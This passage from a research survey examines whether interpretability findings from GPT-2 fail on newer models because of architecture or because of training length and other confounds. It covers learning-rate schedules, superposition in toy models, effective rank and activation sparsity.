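Training length can be a confound, but other variables can also confound its apparent effects. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that earlier studies blamed long training for quantization error without sufficiently controlling for the learning-rate schedule.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) trained models with 51 to 253 million parameters on between 1 and 256 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. At the compute-optimal length, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero gave a lower loss than lowering it along a cosine curve. At 8 and 32 times that length, the cosine curve gave a lower loss. The better schedule depended on training length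 in this way for all four optimizers they tried. Architecture can also interact with training length. Some models' activations become sparser with training and others' become less sparse, depending on the activation function.

A mediator is a step in the causal chain between a cause and its effect. For example, longer training lowers the loss, which may in turn change what a model can do. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes and training lengths while keeping the text, tokenizer and architecture the same. Models with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, and on some tasks performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. Here loss is how training length has its effect, rather than a competing explanation. A researcher who compared only models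 with equal loss would see no effect of length and might wrongly conclude that length doesn't matter.

### An invented two-by-two example

To separate the effects of architecture and training length, a researcher needs models with all four combinations of old or new architecture and short or long training. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how well a GPT-2 finding holds in a model. The numbers in both tables below are invented.

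| Invented example: length explains the gap | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 80 | 30 |
| New architecture | 80 | 30 |

In the full table, longer training lowers the score by 50 points for both architectures, and changing the architecture has no effect at either training length. The released models are the old architecture with short training, which scores 80, and the new architecture with long training, which scores 30. Anyone who saw only these two might attribute the drop to the architecture.

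| Invented example: neither factor has a single effect | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 80 | 80 |
| New architecture | 80 | 30 |

The released models have the same scores as before, but now the finding fails only when the new architecture and long training occur together. The size of the interaction is

$$(30 - 80) - (80 - 80) = -50,$$

which is the effect of length in the new architecture minus its effect in the old one. Asking how much of the drop is due to architecture has no single answer here. If a researcher first lengthens the training of the old model, nothing happens, and the later switch of architecture appears to cause the whole drop. If the researcher switches the architecture first, the longer training appears to cause it. A study with only three of the four cells would therefore blame whichever factor it changed last.

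Real scores also vary by chance, so each cell needs several runs with different random seeds. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, cite a comparison of five GPT-2 small and medium models in which only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models. A finding about one neuron can therefore fail on another GPT-2 with the same architecture and amount of training. Other findings are more robust. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at nearly the same point in training in every seed, but in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

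### Why a checkpoint is not a finished short run

Checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in tokens seen, so an early checkpoint is not the same as a model whose training was planned to end at that point. The usual cosine schedule is

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right),$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T_{\text{end}}$ the planned last one. If the rate ends at a tenth of its peak, as in Pythia, it is still at about 98% of the peak a tenth of the way through. A Pythia checkpoint at 30 billion tokens therefore comes from a model that was still making nearly its largest updates. In a finished run of 30 billion tokens, the rate would have fallen to 10% of the peak. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss at such a checkpoint is higher than the loss of a run planned for that length.

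Comparing two architectures at the same checkpoint is safer than comparing two checkpoints from one run. *ZEMA* (2026) compares a new optimizer with AdamW in runs of 3.2 billion tokens. It notes that the results at 0.4 billion tokens don't show what a run of that length would achieve, but that the comparison between the optimizers is still fair because both followed the same schedule. Similarly, in a two-by-two table of architecture and training length built from checkpoints, it would be fair to compare architectures at the same length, but not to compare lengths within one architecture.

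A researcher can produce models of different training lengths in fewer total steps than separate runs would take by keeping the learning rate constant in one long run, copying the model at several points, and lowering the rate to zero only in the copies. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tested this method on a model with 210 million parameters and found that it matched the loss of well-tuned cosine runs when the final decay took 20% of the steps. With that decay length, ten finished models at equal intervals up to 200,000 steps would take about 380,000 steps in total, compared with 1.1 million for ten separate runs. Developers have started to use the method at scale. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes branching finished models off a constant-rate run, partly so that models with different token budgets would be comparable.

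Even finished runs of different lengths are hard to compare, because the best settings change with training length. Everett and Qiu found that the best weight decay grows roughly with the square root of training length, so a run 100 times longer needs about ten times as much. Keeping the settings fixed leaves the long run badly tuned, but retuning them means the runs differ in more than length. Fixed settings isolate the effect of additional tokens, while retuned settings are closer to how developers train for longer. A study that reported both would show how much the choice matters.

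### Matching models on loss

Matching models on loss avoids having to choose a measure of training length, and it works best when the models share their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that Llama and Mamba models with similar losses on the same training data also had similar losses on many test tasks, despite their different architectures.

Matching models on loss doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because loss also depends on training length. If the new architecture learns faster, it reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so its match is an old model that trained for longer. Matching also removes any effect that training length has through loss, which may be the effect the researcher wants to study.

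Equal loss doesn't guarantee that two models are alike either. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), accuracy on other tasks kept rising with more training steps after the loss had stopped improving, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. The extra steps had this effect only once the loss had levelled off, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Du and colleagues. The result may not apply to GPT-2, whose loss was still falling when OpenAI stopped training. In *Nexus* (2026), a modified optimizer improved the performance of models with the Llama architecture on other tasks while leaving their loss nearly unchanged. All these studies measured performance rather than internals.

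Whether two models count as matched also depends on the text used to compare them. Zhang (2026), in *gpt2-124m-ckpt*, trained a copy of GPT-2 small on DCLM, a public dataset of filtered web text. The copy roughly equals OpenAI's model on multiple-choice tests, scoring 40.8 against 39.2 on one set of easy science questions and 32.9 against 34.3 on a test of completing everyday descriptions. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text is 34.4, much worse than the 25.4 of OpenAI's model. Zhang attributes this gap to the training data.

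### The case for each explanation

Venkatesh (2026) makes the most direct case for architecture as the explanation. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares three Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. Venkatesh switched off heads one at a time, always choosing the most damaging one, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table shows how many heads this took in the two models closest in size.

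| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 1 |

Venkatesh also points out that the 12 heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects six heads at once. This proposed mechanism makes the explanation more credible, but it may also distort the count, because one removal can disable six heads in Qwen but disables only one in Pythia.

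Venkatesh acknowledges that the models also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe, and calls for matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. Venkatesh doesn't discuss training length, although Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Alibaba reports a dataset of 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. If Alibaba trained every model size on the full dataset, Qwen2.5 7B was trained on about 2,400 tokens per parameter, not far from Pythia 160M's 1,900. But disrupting fact recall took 135 removals in Pythia 160M and one in Qwen2.5 7B. Tokens per parameter are unlikely to explain that difference, but total tokens or model size could.

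Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, also sort models by type of attention. Switching off the most important head changed 43 to 63% of answers in the models they label as having separate keys and values, and 20% in those with shared ones. But they put two Qwen2.5 models in the wrong group. When those models are moved to the shared group, its results range from 20 to 63%, and the two groups are no longer clearly separated.

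Nobody seems to have argued directly that findings from GPT-2 fail on newer models because of training length, so the evidence is indirect. The best probably comes from Michaelov and colleagues, who studied how word predictions change during training. At first the predictions mostly reflect how common each word is, then which word usually follows the previous one, and later longer and longer sequences. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV went through these phases in the same order. Training length therefore changed the models' predictions a great deal and architecture changed them little, though the same may not be true of their internals.

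The case for optimizer settings is mostly theoretical. A neural network's loss has many minima, and Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that different optimizers can reach different kinds of solution, not just the same one at different speeds. There is experimental evidence for data in *LLMs on the Line*, where training data affected how loss carries over to other tasks much more than architecture did. Neither paper discusses failed GPT-2 findings. Researchers don't have OpenAI's data or full training recipe, so they would have to test both explanations on replicas of GPT-2.

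### Models available for a controlled test

Much of the material for such a test already exists. llmc's *llm.c Exploration* is a public collection of models with GPT-2's architecture in six sizes, from 124 million to 7.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Most were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Tokens per parameter fall from about 800 in the smallest model to 14 in the largest, so comparing sizes within the collection can't isolate the effect of training length. Other pairs of models come closer to changing one thing at a time. The *Model Card for gpt2-124M-edu-fineweb-10B* describes a finished run on 10 billion tokens, and MuteBuster's *gpt2-muon-124m* is a model with the same architecture trained with Muon, a newer optimizer.

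| Explanation to test | Models to compare | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 124M on 10 billion and on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu | Unique tokens, possibly optimizer settings |
| Learning-rate schedule | 124M with cosine decay and with a constant rate followed by decay | Possibly the peak rate |
| Data | 1.56B on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM | Possibly optimizer settings |
| Optimizer | 124M on 10 billion tokens with AdamW and with Muon | Learning-rate schedule |

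Zhang's model can also be used to study repetition, because Zhang trained it for four passes over 10 billion tokens and saved a copy after each pass. However, the first three copies are mid-schedule checkpoints rather than finished runs.

These models fill only the old-architecture row of the two-by-two table. The other row needs models of the same size with Llama's architecture, trained on the same text for the same lengths. Zhang's run of 40 billion tokens cost about $27. Training a 124-million-parameter model to Llama 3 8B's 1,900 tokens per parameter would take about 236 billion tokens and cost roughly $160 at the same price per token. A researcher could therefore afford to train models with several random seeds for every cell.

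## Superposition

A network has features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. Interpretability methods often measure a feature by how far an activation vector points along the feature's direction, and overlap adds error to that measurement. If GPT-2 and Llama 3 differ in overlap, a finding could hold in one and fail in the other. Toy models give some reasons to expect longer training to produce more superposition and other reasons to expect less, but nobody seems to have tested this directly in a language model.

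### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network so small and artificial that they knew its features in advance. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise lies at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

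$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the narrow layer. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, meaning how much an error on it costs.

Suppose only feature $j$ is active. Before the bias and the ReLU, output $i$ is then $(W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j$. It should be zero for every other feature, so any overlap between $W_i$ and $W_j$ produces an error, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues measured the total interference on feature $i$ as

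$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2,$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A total of 0 means that no other feature shares the direction. At 1 or more, some group of other features can activate output $i$ as strongly as feature $i$ itself does.

Without the ReLU, superposition never lowers the loss, and the best network keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because it turns negative interference into zero, and a slightly negative bias removes weak positive interference too. For example, two features can share one dimension with $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is zero, then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are correct. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, then $h = 0.3$ and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. But if each feature is active on one input in 100,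 independently of the other, both are active on only one in 10,000, while dropping the second feature would cause an error on one in 100.

Whether superposition helps a network therefore depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with 20 features and five dimensions stored only the five most important features when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, more of them shared dimensions, starting with the less important ones. With two features and one dimension, the network switched abruptly from storing one feature to storing both.

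To describe how much room a feature has, they defined its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where the sum now includes $j = i$. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature that the network ignores scores 0. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which belong to pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

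A representation with overlapping feature directions is useful only if the network can read the features back. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition as overlapping directions from which a single decoder of a stated kind recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. The accuracy depends heavily on the kind of decoder. For two features in one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variance as the features become sparser, while the best linear decoder recovers half. The survey also distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A network with orthogonal features can still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions don't line up with the neurons, so counting such neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3 would not show which model has more superposition.

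### Width alone changes interference

Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and GPT-2 small has 768, and this difference affects interference independently of training length. If a random direction in $d$ dimensions has length 1, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. The direction's overlap with any fixed direction has the same distribution as one of its coordinates, so two random directions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$ and a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

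| Random directions | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 1,600 | 4,096 |
| Typical overlap of two directions | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| Typical error in reading one feature while 50 others are active | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Largest overlap of one direction with 50,000 others | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The third row assumes that all active features have a strength of 1, which gives an error of $\sqrt{50/d}$. An error of 0.26 on a feature of strength 1 is a nuisance, and Llama's width cuts it by more than half. The number of features matters much less than the width. At 768 dimensions, increasing the number of directions from 50,000 to 5 million raises the largest overlap only from 0.16 to 0.19.

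A trained network's feature directions aren't random. Related features may lie close together, and frequent ones may be farther from the others. But a finding that depends on interference could fail on Llama 3 only because Llama 3 is wider than GPT-2. A test of training length has to hold width fixed, for example by comparing finished runs that all have 768 dimensions.

### Extra steps in toy models

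Longer training could add features, because rare ones need many steps before the network represents them. It could also reduce overlap, because training starts from random directions that overlap by chance. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found the second effect by accident while reproducing the toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions. Each feature could have its own dimension, so a fully trained network should show no superposition. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8% of the features looked superposed when each was zero on 95% of inputs, and about 82% did when each was zero on 99%. After 8,000 steps every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero, so the apparent superposition was a result of too little training. A rare feature appears in few batches, so training is slow to correct its direction.

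The exact percentages depend on Bal's formula for dimensionality, which omits the scaling of $W_i$ to length 1 and so also varies with the vector's length. A feature at right angles to all the others, but with a squared length of 1.2, would score 0.83 and fall below Bal's cut-off of 0.9 for a feature with its own dimension. Some of the 82% may be of this kind, although the network had clearly not settled by step 1,500. The same omission probably explains a new regime that Bal reports, in which 160 features in 20 dimensions score only 0.08 each despite an average squared length of 1.40. The original formula would give about $0.08 \times 1.40 = 0.11$, close to the $20/160 = 0.125$ that each feature would have if all shared the space equally, so this looks like ordinary superposition.

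Would more training clean up GPT-2 in the same way? On average it hardly could, because the clean-up needs spare room. The average squared overlap of $\nu$ directions in $m$ dimensions can't be lower than

$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}.$$

For Bal's 20 features in 20 dimensions, the lowest possible average overlap is 0, while random directions average 0.05. If each of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens counts as one feature, the lowest possible average is 0.00128 and random directions average 0.00130, so training of any length could lower the average by less than 2%. Training can still rearrange the overlaps so that they fall on pairs of features that are rarely active together. It can also raise the average by moving related features closer together.

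The first effect, the late arrival of rare features, depends on whether superposition is already present. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a toy network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed number. The frequency of the features fell with their rank $i$ as $i^{-a}$, and the fixed numbers fell as $i^{-b}$. When the network was wide enough for all the features, it learned them one after another, from the most to the least frequent, and the loss fell with training time $t$ as

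$$L \propto t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{a + 2b - 1}{a}.$$

With $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, the exponent is about 0.09, so ten times as much training lowers the loss by only 19%. When Chen and colleagues compressed the features into a narrower layer, the network improved on all of them at once. The exponent was then about 1 regardless of $a$ and $b$, so ten times as much training lowers the loss by about 90%, until the layer's limited width stops further progress.

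If language models resemble the narrow network, a briefly trained model would represent every feature that a longer-trained one does, including the rare ones, but less accurately. This inference is tentative because the loss of real language models falls much more slowly than $1/t$. Chen and colleagues also chose the feature directions at random and kept them fixed, so their experiment can't show how training changes overlap.

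### Stored examples and stored features

Elhage's and Chen's networks had an endless supply of new data, whereas OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on many passes over the same 10 billion tokens. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained Elhage's toy model on a fixed set of $K$ examples, with 10,000 features, a sparsity of 99.9% and usually two dimensions. Each run had 50,000 steps, and each step used the whole set, so the network trained on every example 50,000 times.

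With few examples, the network stored the examples themselves. Their hidden vectors $h$ lay at the corners of a regular $K$-sided polygon, while the feature directions looked disordered. With about 5,000 examples or more, the network stored features instead. Five of them formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. Between these two regimes, the geometry was messy, and the loss on new examples rose to a peak before falling again. This pattern, called double descent, contradicts the usual expectation that more data always helps.

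The paper includes comments by Adam Jermyn, a researcher who replicated the experiment and asked what determines where the switch to features occurs. Changing the sparsity moved the switch, but changing the weight decay didn't. In networks with two dimensions, the switch came once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the dataset. The pattern was less tidy in networks with more dimensions, and Jermyn's replication needed about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000.

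By the rule of ten occurrences, WebText is more than large enough for GPT-2 to store the features researchers study. A single pass over 10 billion tokens contains ten instances of any feature active on one token in a billion, and the features studied in GPT-2 small are far more common. Training on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would extend the range to features about 1,500 times rarer, but a model as small as GPT-2 would have little room for them.

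Jermyn also estimated when a network should store one particular example that occurs $R$ times in the dataset. If features have typical strength $A$, a single feature is active in $K(1-S)$ examples, so learning it is worth about $AK(1-S)$. An example has about $n(1-S)$ active features, so storing it is worth about $RnA(1-S)$. Storing the example is the better use of space when

$$RnA(1-S) > AK(1-S), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad R > \frac{K}{n}.$$

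Experiments on larger datasets roughly agreed, with a threshold near $0.4\,K/n$.

If OpenAI had passed over WebText 42 times instead of once, both sides of the inequality would grow by a factor of 42 and the threshold wouldn't change. By this argument, repeating the whole dataset doesn't push a model towards storing passages, but repeating some passages much more often than the rest of the text does. Henighan's runs support this, because networks with enough examples stored features even after 50,000 passes. If so, unique tokens would be a more relevant measure of training length than total tokens.

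Henighan and colleagues note, though, that double descent does depend on the number of passes, as well as on weight decay. With 10,000 examples, near the switch, some networks briefly learned features but lost them by the end of training. It's also unclear what corresponds to an example in a language model, where every token has a different context. I conclude from this study only that GPT-2 was probably not storing passages in place of features.

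### Weight decay as a rival explanation

Weight decay had no effect on Jermyn's threshold, but it has a large effect on how many features a network represents. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, while varying the strength of weight decay, $\gamma$, from $-1$ to 1. For negative values, they replaced the pull towards zero with a pull of each feature's vector towards length 1. They then counted the share of features whose vector was longer than one half:

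$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of features with } \lVert W_i\rVert > 1/2}{n}$$

Networks trained with strong weight decay represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions (about 100 features for 100 dimensions), while those trained with weak or negative weight decay represented nearly all 1,000. This is probably because weight decay shrinks every vector at every step, but a rare feature's vector grows only when the feature appears. The effect held whether feature frequencies fell off quickly or slowly.

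A long run and a short run with different weight decay could therefore differ in superposition for reasons unrelated to length. This is plausible because Everett and Qiu found that the best weight decay increases with training length. The weight decay used for GPT-2 and Llama 3 is unpublished, so nobody outside the companies can check whether it differed. Liu and colleagues trained their toy models until the loss stopped falling, usually for 20,000 steps, and training their larger models for up to 80,000 steps didn't change the final loss. Their results show how much superposition there is at the end of training under a given weight decay, but not how it develops during training.

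Language models don't quite behave like the toy model. Developers normally train them with positive weight decay, yet Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four model families they examined. They suggest the different loss function may be responsible. When a language model predicts tokens, giving even a rare token its own direction helps keep that token's probability low where it doesn't belong.

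### Overlaps in real models, GPT-2 included

For this comparison, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the final output matrix as the feature's direction. They used models that had finished training, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, from Pythia, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's OPT, and all four sizes of GPT-2. No row had a length near zero, so every model represented all its tokens, using far fewer dimensions than it had tokens. GPT-2 small has 65 tokens per dimension. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, but the points were so scattered that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

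A matrix of random numbers would give the same two results. Its rows are also nonzero, and their average squared overlap is $1/m$, as derived above. The measurements confirm that width matters, but they can't distinguish a trained output matrix from an untrained one, let alone a long training run from a short one.

The choice of models doesn't isolate training length. Within Pythia, the wider models had fewer tokens per parameter. GPT-2 also ties its output matrix to its input embeddings, and Pythia doesn't. Liu and colleagues say they did not study the effect of training steps. They expect it to depend on how the angles between directions evolve, which their theory doesn't yet cover.

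They also found that the part of the loss that depends on width $m$ falls as about $m^{-0.91}$ in these models, close to the $1/m$ that strong superposition predicts in their toy model. This indirectly supports superposition in language models, but the result compares models of different widths. Comparing training lengths at one width would need a different test.

### Effective rank is something else

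Researchers have tracked another geometric property, effective rank, through training in detail. It is easy to confuse with superposition because both concern how a model uses its dimensions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran 15,000 web texts through saved checkpoints and collected the final-layer vector of each text's last token. They computed how much these vectors vary along each of their principal directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

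$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

It equals $d$ when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all of it lies along a single line.

Li and colleagues studied Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion. In both families the effective rank fell, rose and fell again, while the loss went down almost steadily.

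| Phase | Effective rank | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly while the learning rate is rising | Outputs are repetitive and ignore context |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | Falls as variance gathers in a few directions | Accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

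The second phase is named after the sum in the formula, which is the entropy of the variance shares. The correlation across checkpoints between effective rank and accuracy on science questions ranged from −0.64 to −0.89 in the five Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, and was −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B. Intermediate layers went through the same phases as the last layer. More phases may follow, because Li and colleagues saw hints of further expansion and compression late in the training of OLMo 2 7B.

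The three phases also appeared in a simple linear model with the same loss function as a language model, but only when some tokens were more frequent than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. If either condition was missing, the compression phase disappeared. The linear model first separated the frequent tokens and later fit in the rare ones by reusing directions that were already strong.

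Training length therefore changes effective rank when the architecture is held fixed, and Pythia's phases all fall within 300 billion tokens. GPT-2 small may have trained on anywhere from 10 billion to over 400 billion tokens, so it could have stopped in either of the later phases. However, the Pythia results come from checkpoints rather than finished runs, so some of the late compression might be due to learning-rate decay.

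Some changes in geometry happen too early for differences in training length to matter. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how a document's token vectors spread out from layer to layer at 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. The pattern changed abruptly between steps 256 and 512, or roughly 0.5 and 1 billion tokens. The GPT-2 models would have reached that point early in their first pass over WebText.

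None of this tells us whether superposition changed. Effective rank can't exceed the number of dimensions, whereas superposition is about how many features a model represents beyond that number. Four arrangements in two dimensions show that either can change without the other:

| Features, each varying independently | Effective rank | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, with equal variance | 2 | No |
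| Two at right angles, one with nine times the variance | 1.38 | No |
| Three spaced 120° apart, with equal variance | 2 | Yes |
| Two pointing in opposite directions | 1 | Yes |

The second row has a lower effective rank than the first because one feature varies more than the other, though the directions are the same. The third row adds a feature and all the directions overlap, but its effective rank is the same as the first row's. The compression phase could similarly come from some features growing stronger or more frequent, with or without new overlap.

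A model with a low effective rank can still represent many features. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia 1B's final vectors, accuracy on the science questions was 85%, compared with 84% before. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 23%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. Much of the useful information was in directions that contribute little to the variance. Song's measure, which is closely related to effective rank, was also low compared with the models' width. In eight trained models with 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, the tokens of one document typically varied along only about 117 effective directions in the later layers.

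### No direct measurement yet

I found no study that directly measures superposition in language models that share an architecture but differ in training length. So the second premise of the confound argument, that the property changes with training length when the architecture is fixed, remains open for superposition. The results from toy models make such a change plausible, but they also suggest that data variety and weight decay could matter as much as the number of tokens processed.

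The main obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Shi's definition requires the features' values, their directions and a decoder, all of which researchers have to estimate in a trained network. Sparse autoencoders supply candidate features, but the number depends partly on the autoencoder.

Researchers could already run a more limited test. They could choose a few hundred properties that they can label in text, such as language or part of speech, and find a direction for each in finished 768-dimensional models trained for different lengths. They would then measure how accurately each property can be read back and how much of the error comes from the other properties. Weighting the overlap between each pair of directions by how often the two properties occur together would capture the overlaps that cause errors. An unweighted average would be a poor measure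 because it starts near its lower limit. Repeating the test at two or more strengths of weight decay would show whether any change was due to training length.

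## Number and density of features

Researchers don't have a complete list of a model's features, so they can't count them before and after further training. Instead they report related numbers, such as how many features or neurons are active on a typical token. Some of these numbers depend heavily on the settings of the measuring tool, while others, such as the share of active neurons, mainly describe the model. With longer training, that share rises in some architectures and falls in others.

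### Four easily confused quantities

An SAE's dictionary is the set of feature directions it learns. Three of the quantities below usually come from such a dictionary, and the activation ratio comes from the model's own neurons.

| Quantity | Meaning | What it depends on besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | How many properties the model represents | Dictionary size, which the experimenter sets |
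| Feature density | Share of tokens on which one feature is active | Text, tokenizer, dictionary size, sparsity setting |
| L0 | Average number of features active on a token | Sparsity setting, which the experimenter chooses |
| Activation ratio | Average share of MLP neurons active on a token | Text, threshold for calling a neuron active |

If a dictionary has $F$ features and feature $i$ has density $p_i$, then

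$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i, \qquad \text{mean density} = \frac{L_0}{F}.$$

An SAE with 24,576 features, 32 of which are active on a typical token, has a mean feature density of 0.13%. An SAE with twice as many features and the same L0 has half that density, even if both reconstruct the same activations.

Neurons are the intermediate numbers inside an MLP, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each layer. Counting the active ones requires a threshold but no second network. With ReLU, a natural choice is to count every neuron whose value isn't zero. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2023) found that 96 to 97% of these values were exactly zero in Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, compared with 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in the first Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. By this standard, nearly every neuron in GPT-2 and Llama 3 is always active, so a useful comparison has to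 ignore neurons that contribute very little.

### More training data, more or fewer active neurons

Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, used a threshold that works for any activation function. In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ adds the vector

$$n_i = w_i^{\text{out}}\,\sigma(w_i^{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

to the layer's output, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. They left out the neurons with the shortest vectors and computed the relative error

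$$\frac{\lVert\sum_{i\in S} n_i\rVert}{\lVert\text{MLP}(x)\rVert},$$

where $S$ is the set of omitted neurons. They allowed the same error in every layer and raised it until perplexity on held-out text was 1% worse. The activation ratio is the share of neurons that remain. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this method counted 61% fewer neurons as active than counting every nonzero value did.

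Luo and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings, on Llama's general design. At each of five sizes they trained one version with ReLU and one with SiLU. They measured checkpoints along the way and fitted the activation ratio $A$ as a function of the number of training tokens $T$, in billions:

$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(T) = A_0 + e^{\,b - cT^{\alpha}}, \qquad A_{\text{SiLU}}(T) = A_0 - \frac{c}{T^{\alpha}}$$

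The constants differ between models, but $c$ and $\alpha$ are always positive, so the ReLU curve falls towards its limit $A_0$ and the SiLU curve rises towards its own. The smallest ReLU model has $A_0 = 0.061$, $b = -0.015$, $c = 3.20$ and $\alpha = 0.101$. The smallest SiLU model has $A_0 = 0.409$, $c = 0.102$ and $\alpha = 0.479$. The next table gives values from the fitted curves.

| Model | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Limit |
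|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B, ReLU | 7.9% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.1B, SiLU | 37.5% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| 1.2B, ReLU | 9.8% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 1.2B, SiLU | 32.4% | 37.6% | 38.2% |

This is an interaction between architecture and training length, because the effect of more tokens depends on the activation function. For the 0.1B models, the effect of going from 10 to 100 billion tokens differs between SiLU and ReLU by

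$$(39.8 - 37.5) - (6.7 - 7.9) = 3.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Longer training makes neurons sparser in ReLU models but less sparse in SiLU models, so a result from one type of model cannot be generalized to the other.

The interaction is small next to the effect of the activation function. The ratio differs by about 32 points between the 0.1B ReLU model after 10 billion training tokens and the 0.1B SiLU model after 100 billion. Almost 30 of those points are already present when both models have trained on 10 billion tokens. For this property, switching from ReLU to SiLU therefore has a far larger effect than training length.

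Luo and colleagues avoided a common problem with checkpoints by keeping the learning rate constant after a warmup and lowering it only in a final stage, so their checkpoints differ in tokens seen but hardly in learning rate. However, they found the allowed error on the last five checkpoints of each run and applied it to all the earlier ones, where it may have raised perplexity by more or less than the intended 1%. Part of the measured change could come from this mismatch.

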